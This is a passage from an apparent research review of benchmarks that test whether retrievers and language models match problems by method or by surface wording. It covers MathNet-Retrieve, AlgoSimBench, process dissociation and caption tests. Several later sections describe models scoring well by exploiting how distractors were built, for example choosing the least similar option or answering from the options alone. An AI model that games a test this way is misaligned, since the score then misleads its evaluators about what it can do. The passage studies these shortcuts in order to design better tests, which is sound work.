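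The definition of a correct result is a bigger problem. For the remote control query, a trajectory for putting a remote control in an armchair counts as a miss under the first two definitions, although the procedure is the same. Such trajectories stay in the collection and naturally rank high. With Qwen, the first result was the right type of task for 75.4% of queries, but it also had a different object for only 17.8%. For the other 57.6%, the first result had the right procedure and the same object. These results make up 70% of Qwen's misses under the first definition, compared with 70% for Gemini and 45% for MiniLM.

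These figures also give a lower limit on how often each retriever found the right type of task when its first result involved a different object. Qwen's first result was the wrong type for 24.6% of the queries. Even if all of those results involved a different object, the right type would make up 17.8 out of 42.4, or 42%, of its first results with a different object. For Gemini the figure is at least 38%. Only about 17% of the collection is the right type for a typical query, so both models' rankings clearly reflect something about the procedure. MiniLM's lower limit is 16%, which doesn't show whether its rankings do too.

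The trajectories therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one Rashid and Kellis draw. The retrievers prefer a match in both procedure and object to a match in procedure alone, which is often what a user would want. Removing every trajectory with the same object as the query, then recalculating chance, would test whether the retrievers can match procedures without a shared object.

### A reranker that counts shared words

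To find out whether wording helps or hurts in a benchmark, Rashid and Kellis took the top ten results for each query and sorted them again by a simple wording score. The score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- the number of distinct words that the two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either
- a measure of how few single-character edits turn one text into the other
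- the ratio of their lengths.

In the published wording of the divisor problem, the original and the near miss share 16 of 17 distinct words, counting letters and numbers as words, so the first number is 0.94. That number is 0.58 for the easy version and 0.31 for the theatre story, so sorting by shared words would put the near miss first.

They report the effect as a share of the recoverable gap:

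$$\frac{\text{Hit@1 after} - \text{Hit@1 before}}{\text{Hit@10} - \text{Hit@1 before}}$$

The denominator is the most a reranker could gain, since it can only reorder the top ten results. On MathNet's easy level, the word-based reranker lowered Hit@1 by 9.1% of the gap with Gemini and 4.8% with Qwen, leaving both at about 4.4%. On the household tasks, the reranker closed 26% to 36% of the gap for all three retrievers by requiring a different object.

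In the scoring model, the reranker adds weight to the surface match. This raises the score if the targets in the top ten are closer to the query in wording than their competitors are, and lowers it if they are further away. The reranker's effect therefore shows whether wording is an aligned or a reversed cue among those candidates. Wording is a reversed cue in MathNet because of its near misses. It is an aligned cue in ALFWorld, where instructions come from a few templates, so words such as "heat" and "clean" often identify the type of task even when the object changes. On the 40 queries from Krishnan's benchmark, a version of the reranker that compared only 14 action verbs reproduced most of the gain, while one that left out verbs and common function words gained little.

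This check is useful and takes little effort, but the sign alone can mislead. At MathNet's hard level, the reranker had no effect because Hit@1 was already zero and could not fall further. In the household test, the retrievers compared the instruction with a whole trajectory, while the reranker compared it with only the task description, so some of the gain may come from leaving out the agent's steps. Embedding the descriptions alone would show how much.

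Shared wording can also help because a benchmark defines relevance by it. *FormBench* (2026), which tests search over patents for chemical formulations, bases a passage's relevance on how many named entities it shares with the query. On its C1 test, BM25 had an nDCG@10 of 0.375, compared with 0.009 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. A reranker based on shared words would probably help there, but the result would be weak evidence about whether either system understands the chemistry.

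### What language models recover

Rashid and Kellis also gave the query and its top ten results to three language models, GLM-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They asked each model to choose the candidate that needs the same method as the query, then moved its choice to first place. With short prompts that asked only for an answer, the models closed 5% to 63% of the gap in mathematics and 43% to 76% in the household tasks. Every combination of model, retriever and level improved.

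The models differed greatly at the two levels of disguise. Rashid and Kellis say that Haiku's gains fell under heavier disguise, from 58% of the gap at the easy level to 5% at the hard level with Gemini's results. But the query and the ten candidates are the same at both levels, so both figures come from the same choices, scored against different targets. The table converts the gains into the share of queries for which each version ranked first.

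| Reranker for Gemini's top ten | Easy version first | Hard version first | Either |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 12.2% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.8% | 5.8% | 26.6% |
| Flash-Lite, reasoning step by step | 50.4% | 12.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8% | 3.0% | 64.8% |

Haiku found an equivalent problem for at least 64.8% of the queries, and counting its choices of the medium version would raise this figure. It scored low at the hard level mostly because it chose an easier equivalent when one was available. This was harder to avoid because Haiku was told that exactly one candidate needed the same method, when there could be three.

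The same thing probably explains a result that surprised Rashid and Kellis. When Flash-Lite answered without reasoning first, it ranked the hard version first for 24.6% of the queries. Reasoning step by step halved that figure but roughly doubled the model's gain at the easy level. Some of its reasoning described the chosen problem as "a direct restatement" of the query, which is a good reason to choose a problem if the aim is to find an equivalent one.

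Similarly, 72% to 88% of the models' remaining errors in the household tasks were trajectories that followed the right procedure but involved an object the scoring rule excluded.

Part of the improvement in mathematics may come from memorised problems. With Gemini as the retriever at the hard level, Flash-Lite gained 19.8 percentage points more on problems from three well-known competitions than on the rest (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 33.2). Five other combinations of model and retriever showed smaller differences in the same direction, all compatible with zero. A Gemini model also wrote MathNet's variants, so Flash-Lite may find that style of rewriting easier to recognise.

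### Equivalence without planted near misses

Scores are much higher in some other tests of mathematical equivalence. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (Ye, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether retrievers could match English descriptions of theorems and definitions with their versions in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the right version first 61.9% of the time, and the best existing model, F2LLM-v2-14B, 68.0%.

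The collection had more than 130,000 statements, slightly more than MathNet's, so its size doesn't explain why the same Qwen model scored only 8.6% at MathNet's easy level. A likelier explanation for the gap is that nobody added near misses to this collection that copied the query's wording. Shared wording also tends to help the search, because an English statement about compact sets and its Lean version will usually both contain the word "compact".

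Ye and colleagues made a second test, MELD, in which wording is less helpful for finding the right statement. It has 270 pairs of equivalent statements from nine pairs of mathematical fields. For example, set theory defines the identity map by what it does to each element of a set, while category theory defines it by how it combines with other maps. The query is a statement from one field, and the target is the equivalent statement in the other field's vocabulary. The collection also includes dozens of statements in the query's vocabulary.

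Existing retrievers ranked the target first for 2.8% to 25.0% of MELD's statements. These scores are far above the chance level of 1 in 539, or 0.2%, but well below those in the Lean test. MELD seems to be an intermediate case. Statements from the query's own field share its vocabulary, so similar wording often favors the wrong statement, but they concern different facts and don't resemble the query as closely as MathNet's near misses do.

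Ye and colleagues also trained two retrievers to give similar embeddings to the English and Lean versions of a statement. This raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score on MELD from 17.0% to 27.2%, although MELD contains no Lean. This is some evidence that training on unlike descriptions of the same mathematics teaches a retriever more than to translate between two formats. Adding near misses to the training data made the results worse, so the final models don't use them. That may be due to this particular training method, but it suggests that training on more near misses isn't a reliable remedy.

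### Effects on problem solving

Better retrieval should help a model solve more problems by showing it the solution to a similar one. Wen and colleagues tested this with seven language models on 35 olympiad problems, which experts had each paired with another real problem that uses a related idea. Under human grading, the models averaged 61.9% without an example, 66.5% with a problem and solution chosen by an embedding model, and 67.3% with the experts' choice.

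Both kinds of help raised the average by about five points, and the experts' choice was hardly better than the embedding model's. When language models graded the same answers, the averages were 62.2% without help, 60.5% with the embedding model's choice and 65.4% with the experts', so retrieval by embedding appeared to hurt slightly. There are only 35 problems, so each is worth almost three points of a model's score, and the standard errors for single models are as large as 8.5 points. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rise from 84.8% to 97.3% with the experts' choice is promising, but it is the best result among seven models.

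Rashid and Kellis used a larger set of 210 problems and a more extreme comparison. They gave DeepSeek-v4-flash either no help, an unrelated problem with similar wording, or an equivalent problem with its solution. The model solved 67% to 70% of the problems in all three conditions. When given the equivalent problem, it solved 10 problems that it had failed without help, but failed 13 that it had solved without help.

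The main obstacle was that about 31% of the answers hit the output limit before they were complete. On the 127 problems that the model finished in all three conditions, it was right at least 97.6% of the time, so retrieval had almost no room to improve accuracy. The experiment therefore can't show whether good retrieval would help a model that finishes its answers but gets many of them wrong.

*Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models on 81 competitive programming problems. The models solved 17.9% (87 of 486 attempts) without help, 17.3% (84) with random solved problems in the prompt, and 20.4% (99) with solved problems that an embedding model judged similar. The result is encouraging, but the gain of 12 successes over no help is small enough to be due to chance. The retriever compared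 only problem descriptions, so some of the problems it chose may have shared a story with the target problem but not a solution method. The study had no condition in which experts chose problems by method.

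## What a score below chance shows about a model

It is tempting to read BM25's 12.7% on AlgoSimBench as proof that BM25 matches problems by their wording. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. A system whose choices have nothing to do with the answer key scores 25% on average.
2. This system scores reliably less than 25%.
3. Its choices therefore depend on something that is more common among the wrong options than the right ones.
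4. The designers made wording that something.
5. The system therefore relies on wording.

The first step is arithmetic, but it doesn't cover a system that always picks the longest option, since the distractors could be longer than the targets on average. The second step is statistical, and all ten retrievers except SFR-Embedding-Code meet it. The third step follows from the first two but doesn't identify the "something". If the researchers had filtered the questions against the system itself, for example, it could be any mixture of that system's own mistakes.

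The fourth step is the weakest. Li and Mooney chose the options with an embedding model, so their distractors have high similarity scores under that model, and those scores may reflect more than wording.

### Length, format and source

In the question about Orac and the least common multiples, the reference problem and all three distractors come from Codeforces, while the target comes from AtCoder. Codeforces problems often have a named character and a story, while AtCoder problems tend to be terse. In Li and Mooney's collection, the average statement has 507 tokens on Codeforces and 346 on AtCoder. A system that matched problems only by site would get this question wrong. AtCoder supplies only 14% of the problems, but a rule that picks the least similar candidate would tend to choose AtCoder problems.

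Length alone can change a similarity score. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. Between 10 and 150 words, the average cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with an embedding from DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, a model trained to compare sentences. With a third model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

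The embeddings of longer comments pointed closer to the direction that all the embeddings share, which made them more similar to every other embedding. If the same holds for contest problems, the selection would favor long distractors and short targets, and some retrievers could score below chance without using the reference problem. Contest statements are mostly longer than 150 words, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. The score of a program that always picked the longest option would give a quick indication.

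Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, that a text's source and language bias embedding similarity. Removing information about them from the vectors improved similarity measures for every embedding and task they tried. The same method could be used to remove information about the contest site from AlgoSimBench's embeddings and measure how much the scores rise. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) cites evidence that neural retrievers favor text written by language models over comparable human text. This preference shouldn't affect the choice between near misses and equivalents in MathNet-Retrieve, because the same model wrote both.

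BM25 seems to be better evidence for wording, since it responds only to shared words and text length. But Li and Mooney used only the four options as its collection, which makes the rarity weights much more even. By the formula given earlier, a word in just one option has a weight of about 1.2, roughly 11 times the weight of a word in all four (about 0.11). In the collection of 1,000 problems, the weight of "friends" is about 6,000 times that of "the". Stock phrases and other features of house style therefore count for more than they would in an ordinary search.

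The low scores therefore support the conclusion that the retrievers rely on surface features of the statements, which is slightly broader than the fifth step. The difference affects how to fix the problem, because removing the story won't help a retriever that favors long texts.

### Rewriting the problems

Changing the text while keeping the same questions is a more direct test than a single score. Besides using summaries without a story, Li and Mooney replaced the statements with correct programs written by human experts and with solutions drafted by language models. The table shows how often each retriever then ranked the target first. The scores for summaries and drafts are averages over the seven language models that wrote them.

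| Retriever | Statements | Summaries | English drafts | Program drafts | Expert programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GraphCodeBERT | 6.7% | 24.3% | 30.2% | 34.0% | 35.6% |
| CodeRankEmbed | 7.7% | 24.0% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 36.3% |
| Jina-Code-V2 | 10.4% | 25.3% | 32.4% | 32.7% | 42.8% |
| BM25 | 12.7% | 29.6% | 43.7% | 40.4% | 32.6% |
| BART | 13.2% | 25.8% | 31.9% | 30.6% | 33.3% |
| CodeSage-v2 | 15.2% | 22.1% | 30.8% | 26.7% | 39.1% |
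| SFR-Embedding-Code | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.7% | 32.3% | 39.6% |

The summaries bring scores back to roughly chance without changing the problems or the answer key, so something they removed must have caused most of the deficit. This is good evidence that surface features were responsible. It doesn't show which ones, because a formal summary removes the story, the names, the house style and probably most of the differences in length at once.

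Summaries that garbled the problems would also bring scores back to 25%, but not above it. BM25 scored 39.3% with o3-mini's summaries, compared with 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini's. One possible reason is that o3-mini partly solved the problems while restating them, for example by replacing a story about roads with a standard description of a graph.

With expert programs, all the retrievers scored above chance, including BM25, whose 32.6% is 3.5 standard errors above chance. The retrievers hadn't changed. BM25 still counted shared words, but words in programs have more to do with the method. Relying on surface features can therefore hurt or help depending on the text, and a score below chance doesn't mean that a retriever is useless for matching methods.

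### Comparing attempted solutions

Expert programs aren't much help in practice, because someone searching for a similar problem usually hasn't solved the first one yet. Li and Mooney's alternative, attempted solution matching, replaces them with drafts:

1. A language model tries to solve each problem separately, without seeing the multiple-choice question. It writes either an explanation in English or a program in Python.
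2. The drafts take the place of the reference problem and the options.
3. A retriever, or a language model, picks the option whose draft is most like the reference problem's.

An earlier method, Episodic Retrieval, compared a model's draft with human solutions. Li and Mooney compare drafts only with other drafts by the same model, which avoids differences in coding style.

BM25 did best with English drafts, averaging 43.7% and reaching 52.2% with drafts by DeepSeek-R1. Li and Mooney suggest keywords are the reason. An English draft often names its algorithm, and a word like "knapsack" is a strong clue that two problems belong together. With the drafts, shared words pointed toward the right match instead of away from it. A program can implement the same algorithm without naming it, which may be why BM25 scored lower with experts' correct programs than with models' English drafts.

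The method also improved the scores of all twelve language models when they chose an answer themselves. These are some of the results:

| Language model | Statements | Summaries | English drafts | Program drafts | Expert programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.8% | 26.1% | 33.3% | 31.3% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 38.1% | 53.2% | 53.0% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.2% | 45.0% | 54.7% | 53.0% | 70.5% |
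| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 57.7% | 69.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini | 65.9% | 63.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% | 72.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 45.1% | 44.2% | 54.8% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

Drafting takes extra computation, but this doesn't fully explain the gains. GPT-4o-mini scored 43.8% with English drafts, slightly above GPT-4o's 41.5% with the statements. Qwen3-4B scored 47.3% with English drafts and its reasoning mode off, compared with 43.3% with the statements and the mode on. In both comparisons, the setup with drafts cost less than a sixth as much. The models evidently had information about the methods that they didn't use when their only task was to compare problems.

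Comparing draft programs raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 35.6% to 42.5% and Qwen3-4B's from 43.3% to 53.9%, even though each model wrote correct programs for fewer than a fifth of the problems. A wrong program can still be informative if it uses the right algorithm but has a bug, or if the model misunderstands two related problems in the same way. Li and Mooney give the second explanation in the first version of their paper. Checking how many of the failed programs used the labeled algorithm would show which explanation matters more.

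Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have had more trouble choosing the algorithm. It scored almost the same as DeepSeek-R1 with expert programs but 17 points lower with its own. Li and Mooney infer that its failed attempts often used the wrong method.

Li and Mooney also used the program drafts to choose a solved example to show a model before each of 307 USA Computing Olympiad problems. GPT-4o solved 17.3% of the problems with no example, 16.9% with an example chosen by comparing problem statements, and 19.9% with one chosen by comparing drafts. Choosing by drafts solved about eight more problems than using no example, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

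### Do language models rely on wording too?

Summaries helped the retrievers a great deal but barely helped language models that chose an answer directly. Li and Mooney say that summarising hurt all but two of the twelve models, although their results show small gains for five. The largest gain, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is about three questions out of 402, and the largest drop, for DeepSeek-R1, is about 24.

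Li and Mooney suggest that language models can already ignore superficial similarity. The retrieval results support this because they show that the summaries removed the misleading cue. With GPT-4o's summaries, BM25 rose from 12.7% to 25.8%, while GPT-4o itself fell by 3.4 points. If GPT-4o had been following the wording on 30% of the questions, turning those answers into guesses should have raised its score by 7.5 points.

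But a summary can also omit a condition or get one wrong, which would lower the score. DeepSeek-R1's drop suggests that such errors can lower a score by at least six points. For a model whose score didn't change, a loss of that size could hide reliance on wording in up to 24% of the questions. Heavy reliance is therefore unlikely for most of these models, but some reliance is still possible. Having experts correct the summaries would remove most of the uncertainty.

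A model's wrong answers are weak evidence that it followed the wording, because all three distractors resemble the reference problem and a model that failed to work out the method would also pick one of them. If one of the distractors were unlike the reference problem, a model that followed the wording would avoid it, while one that guessed would pick it as often as the others.

### Separating ability from reliance on a cue

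Under the mixture model, a score depends on two unknowns: how often a system finds the method and how often it follows the cue. A single score cannot determine both. Adding the system's score on aligned items, in which the cue points to the right answer, makes this possible because that score depends on the same two unknowns in a different way.

The psychologist Larry Jacoby used this idea in 1991 to study memory. People may call a word "old" because they recollect seeing it or just because it feels familiar, and an ordinary recognition test can't distinguish the two. *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026) describes Jacoby's solution, process dissociation. In one experiment, people read some words and solved anagrams for others, then heard a second list. They had to say "old" to any word from the experiment in one test, and only to words they had heard in the other.

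For a word that someone had read, recollection and familiarity both favor "old" in the first test. In the second test, familiarity still favors "old", but recollecting where the word came from favors "new". If recollection has probability $R$, familiarity has probability $F$, and the two are independent, the probability of answering "old" is $R + F(1-R)$ in the first test and $F(1-R)$ in the second. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives $R$.

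In a benchmark, aligned items play the part of the first test and items with a reversed cue play the part of the second:

$$R = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{aligned}) - P(\text{error that follows the cue} \mid \text{reversed})$$

$$F = \frac{P(\text{error that follows the cue} \mid \text{reversed})}{1 - R}$$

Here $R$ is the probability that a system finds the method, and $F$ is the probability that it follows the cue when it doesn't. Suppose each item has two options, and a system gets 80% of aligned items right but follows the cue to the wrong answer on 50% of reversed ones. Then $R$ is 0.80 − 0.50, or 0.30, and $F$ is 0.50/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.71.

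Psychologists also use these formulas outside memory research. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* applies them to a task in which people see a face and then identify an object as a gun or a tool. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation* uses them to separate people's own view of a scene from their automatic sense of what someone else can see. In *Automatic and Controlled Components of Judgment and Decision Making*, Ferreira, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2006) used the procedure to separate rules of thumb from rule-based reasoning, which is the closest human parallel to separating a cue from a method.

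### What the estimates assume

The 0.71 in the example includes guesses that matched the cue by chance. With two options, a system that ignored the cue and guessed whenever it failed to find the method would have an $F$ of 0.5. If the system follows the cue with probability $f$ and otherwise guesses, then $F = f + (1-f)/2$, so $f$ is only 0.43. Guessing doesn't affect $R$ because it adds the same amount to both rates in the subtraction.

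The formulas also assume that the system follows the method when the method and the cue conflict. If it follows the cue instead, the same two results imply that the cue determines 30% of the answers and that the system finds the method on 43% of the rest, so its ability without a misleading cue would be 0.43 instead of 0.30. A third set of items, in which neither option resembles the reference problem, could show which assumption is correct. The score on those items should be 65% if the system follows the method in a conflict and about 71% if it follows the cue.

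Independence is a more serious concern, especially for retrievers, which combine wording and method into one score. Suppose a retriever chooses between two options. The method gives the target an advantage of 0.5, wording adds 1 on aligned items and subtracts 1 on reversed ones, and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1. The retriever then gets 93.3% of the aligned items right and follows the cue on 69.1% of the reversed ones, so the estimate of ability, $R$, is 0.24. If the effect of wording is half as strong, the figures are 84.1% and 50.0%, and $R$ rises to 0.34 even though the retriever is no more sensitive to the method.

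Researchers can check for this by changing the strength of the cue and seeing whether $R$ stays the same. Balota describes an encouraging example from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. The estimate for word reading was 0.56 when most of the words matched their colours and 0.30 when most didn't. The estimate for colour naming barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.88.

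Other experiments have given the process-dissociation approach less support. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports that dividing people's attention, or changing the proportion of old words in the test, changed the estimate of familiarity, even though familiarity is supposed to be automatic. In another study that Balota describes, more time to study the words raised recollection but lowered familiarity. Jacoby attributed this to the instructions, and after rewriting them he got results consistent with recollection and familiarity being independent.

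*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises the use of process dissociation in research on moral judgment, partly because the technique assumes that a process, once engaged, always produces its intended answer. This assumption could also fail for contest problems, because a model might correctly solve the reference problem by a method other than the labeled one and match it to a distractor, which would count as following the cue.

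Adding aligned items to AlgoSimBench would also require changing its existing questions. A model that guessed at random would get 25% of the aligned items right but pick one of the three lookalike distractors on 75% of the reversed ones, so its estimated ability would be −0.5. To avoid this, each question should have exactly one option that resembles the reference problem. That option should be the target in aligned items and a distractor in reversed ones, and the resemblance should be equally strong in both. This may be difficult with existing problems, because the target must share a label with the reference problem and few problems do.

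### Evidence from language models

Nobody appears to have used Jacoby's procedure to measure how much a language model relies on a cue. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) uses it in a study of language models, but to measure the moral inclinations of the human participants. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) is closer in aim, since it divides a model's multiple-choice answers into reasoning, memorisation and guessing by moving the options around. But it defines memorisation as preferring an option because of its position, so it doesn't measure reliance on wording.

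Some benchmarks already contain the right kinds of items. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) has about 1,100 questions in which a system reads a story and chooses which of two others has the same moral, such as "no pain, no gain". The right story may be near the first one (with similar characters, actions or places) or far from it, and so may the wrong story, or distractor. Near matches with far distractors are aligned items, far matches with near distractors have a reversed cue, and the other two combinations keep the cue roughly balanced. Without worked examples, the language models of the time largely recognised near matches, but GPT-4 scored below chance on far ones. Estimating $R$ and $F$ from the results for each combination would show how much of that low score came from surface similarity and how much from failing to find the moral.

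Results from a simpler task in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) show the value of a second measurement. Language models had to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it, giving one response for X or C and another for B or V. The models were almost perfect when the surrounding letters had the same response as the middle one, as in XXCXX, but were right only about 40% to 60% of the time when the responses differed, as in BBCBB. People get about 93% to 96% of the second kind right.

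A score of 50% on BBCBB-type strings doesn't by itself show that a model was guessing. A model that guessed on many strings couldn't also be almost perfect on the XXCXX type, unless it guessed only when the letters conflicted. If the two processes work in the same way on both types, $R$ is about 0.4 to 0.6, and the surrounding letters decided nearly all the remaining answers. The estimate of $F$ is less informative, because it always equals 1 when a model gets every aligned item right.

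## What a high score shows when the right answer is the least similar one

Even if a low score on AlgoSimBench shows that a system relies on surface features, a high score does not by itself show that a system has worked out the methods. Wording still carries information about the right answer when the cue is reversed. A program that always picked the option worded least like the reference problem could score very well, even though it would use wording just as blindly as BM25 does.

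Li and Mooney's selection rule means that their embedding model always ranks the target as the least similar option. Anyone who had that model could get all 402 questions right, without knowing what a binary search is, by choosing the option it ranks last.

### The least-similar strategy with other scorers

Other scorers agree only partly with the selecting model. Nobody has published how often each one ranks the target last, but the accuracy and mean reciprocal rank in the first version of Li and Mooney's paper set an upper limit. Let $a$ be the share of questions on which a scorer ranks the target first, $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ the shares for the other places, and $m$ the mean reciprocal rank. Then

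$$a + r_2 + r_3 + r_4 = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a + \frac{r_2}{2} + \frac{r_3}{3} + \frac{r_4}{4} = m.$$

Eliminating $r_2$ gives

$$r_4 = 2 + 2a - 4m - \tfrac{2}{3}r_3.$$

The share in last place is therefore largest when the target never comes third. For BERT, with $a = 0.052$ and $m = 0.407$, that share is at most 47.6%. The table gives this limit for five of the ten retrievers. It also gives $(1-a)/3$, the expected score from ruling out the most similar option and guessing among the other three.

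| Retriever | Pick the most similar | Pick the least similar | Rule out the most similar, then guess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 5.2% | at most 48% | 31.6% |
| CodeBERT | 7.0% | at most 52% | 31.0% |
| TF-IDF | 9.5% | at most 47% | 30.2% |
| BM25 | 12.7% | at most 43% | 29.1% |
| SFR-Embedding-Code | 21.6% | at most 39% | 26.1% |

The true scores for the least-similar strategy are probably well below these limits. If BERT ranks the target third on 30% of the questions, it ranks it last on about 28%, so choosing the least similar option would barely beat guessing. A score of zero would even be consistent with the published figures. Ruling out the most similar option is safer because its expected score doesn't depend on the rest of the ranking, but it gains less than seven points over guessing.

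Picking the least similar option under any one of the ten retrievers would score at most 52%, the limit for CodeBERT. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all scored higher than that when they read the problem statements, so this strategy can't account for their results. A combination of several retrievers might match the selecting model more closely, though, and score higher than any of them alone.

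Neither version of the paper reports a least-similar baseline, and nobody else appears to have published one. It would be easy to calculate, since Li and Mooney's public dataset marks the target and distractors for every question.

The language models tested probably weren't relying on picking the odd story. The prompt asked for the most algorithmically similar problem, and a model that hadn't seen how the questions were made had little reason to prefer an unfamiliar story. The results with summaries are better evidence. The summaries removed most of the difference in wording, which should have greatly lowered the score of a model that relied on picking the odd story, but the average score barely fell. Losing that cue could still explain part of DeepSeek-R1's larger drop.

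Newer models may be better at using clues in a test's design to find the answer. A model that reasons at length could identify three options as decoys because they retell the reference problem's story.

### Finding the answer without the reference problem

A model may be able to find the least similar option without seeing the reference problem. Suppose each distractor has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the reference problem and the target has a similarity of 0.62. If the options have nothing else in common, the similarity between any two of them is the product of their similarities to the reference problem. Two distractors then have a similarity of 0.81 to each other, but the target has a similarity of only 0.56 to each distractor, so comparing the options with each other is enough to identify the target.

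In the question about Orac, for example, picking the only option without a named character would probably give the right answer.

The labels may also help a system eliminate wrong options. Li and Mooney allowed a problem to serve as a distractor even if no other problem had the same labels, but such a problem can never be a target. A system that knew which problems had unique labels could rule them out. Someone could use the released labels to count how many questions this affects.

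Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, found an odd-one-out cue in VCR, a benchmark of four-option questions about images. Its designers took the distractors from the right answers to other questions, using a procedure called adversarial matching. For question $p_i$ with right answer $a_i$, the procedure favours a candidate $a_j$ with a high value of

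$$\log S_{\text{rel}}(p_i, a_j) + \lambda \log\bigl(1 - S_{\text{sim}}(a_i, a_j)\bigr).$$

The $S_{\text{rel}}$ term rewards relevance to the question, and the $S_{\text{sim}}$ term penalises similarity to the right answer, so that a distractor isn't accidentally correct. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. As a result, the distractors were more similar to each other (0.36 on average) than to the right answer (0.31). A model trained on the options alone, with no question or image, got 51.8% right, about twice chance.

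In VCR, too, picking the option that shared the most words and short phrases with the question gave the right answer 66.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues then selected about 2,700 questions on which models given only part of the input did poorly and the options had similar overlap with the question. On this set, the word-matching rule fell to 48.7%, but VL-BERT, a model trained on the full task, only fell from 75.5% to 72.8%. So a shortcut can be available without accounting for most of a model's score.

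More recent work has found the same weakness in many text benchmarks. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small language model, reached strikingly high scores on popular benchmarks after training on the options without the questions. One attempted fix was a new version of TruthfulQA with only one wrong option per question. With two options, neither can be the odd one out, but the paper points out that choosing between two may be easier. A model could also still pick the right answer without the question if true and false answers differed in any consistent way.

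Models can also do this without special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models only the answer options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, the school science test. The options for one question, about the best way to demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the team replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle, which was wrong.

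But a correct answer without the question isn't always a sign of a flawed test, because inferring the missing question from four facts about science takes some knowledge of science. The models often tried to do this. On ARC, the question they inferred matched the original for 83% of their correct answers and 9% of their incorrect ones.

This defence would be much weaker for AlgoSimBench. Each option is a complete problem with its own method, and nothing in the four texts indicates which method the missing reference problem needs. If a model scored well above 25% without the reference problem, its score would almost have to come from how the options were selected or from memorised answers.

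### Captions that reveal the answer

In tests of image understanding, preventing one shortcut can create another. Several benchmarks ask a model to choose between an image's real caption and an altered one, to check whether it does more than recognise the objects. Programs made many of the altered captions by replacing or rearranging words, producing sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse."

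A model doesn't need the picture to reject that caption. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tried two models that read only the text, one that judges whether a sentence is plausible and one that judges its grammar. On nine of ten tasks, a text-only model beat all 17 of the CLIP models they tested, which did see the images. They built a replacement benchmark of 7,512 examples in four steps:

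1. ChatGPT wrote new altered captions, with instructions to make them fluent and sensible.
2. People removed any altered caption that was still true of the image.
3. The plausibility and grammar models scored both captions in each example. The team placed the example on a grid according to how far the real caption was ahead or behind on each score.
4. For each cell of the grid, the team found the opposite cell, where the altered caption was ahead by the same amounts, and randomly removed examples from the fuller one until the two were equal.

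This makes plausibility and grammar balanced cues rather than reversed ones. The plausibility model scored about 49% on the new benchmark and the grammar model 50%, so reversing their choices would gain almost nothing. People scored 97% to 100%.

Hsieh and colleagues also used SugarCrepe to recheck a popular method that trains models to reject altered captions. After training on captions with replaced words, a CLIP model scored 94.5% on older-style captions of the same kind, compared with 77.1% after ordinary training and 95.3% for people. On SugarCrepe's replaced-word captions, the same training raised the score only from 84.8% to 88.3%. Most of the apparent gain on the older-style captions probably came from learning what altered captions looked like. A retriever trained on questions made by AlgoSimBench's rule could likewise learn to prefer unfamiliar stories, which would raise its score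 even if it learned nothing about algorithms.

SugarCrepe has shortcuts of its own. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained captioning models and tested them on it without the images. The best averaged 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for a standard CLIP model that was given the images.

Length was one of the cues. In some examples, the altered caption adds an object to the real one, so it is usually longer. The team scored both captions with LLaMA2-13B, a language model, by adding up the log probabilities of their words or word fragments. A longer caption has more negative terms and tends to get a lower total, so picking the caption with the higher total was right 92.0% of the time. Dividing each total by the caption's length lowered accuracy to 16.3%, which is far below chance. But there are only two options, so reversing every choice would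 raise accuracy to 83.7%, making this scorer nearly as useful for cheating as the first.

The balancing worked for the scorers that Hsieh and colleagues used but not for similar ones. In Udandarao and colleagues' tests, the original grammar model averaged 52.7%, while two other models from the same family averaged 67.8% and 68.5%. AlgoSimBench has one advantage here because its targets and distractors are all real contest problems. The caption tests mix human-written sentences with machine-generated ones, so a text-only model has many more differences to detect.

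### How high a perfect system could score

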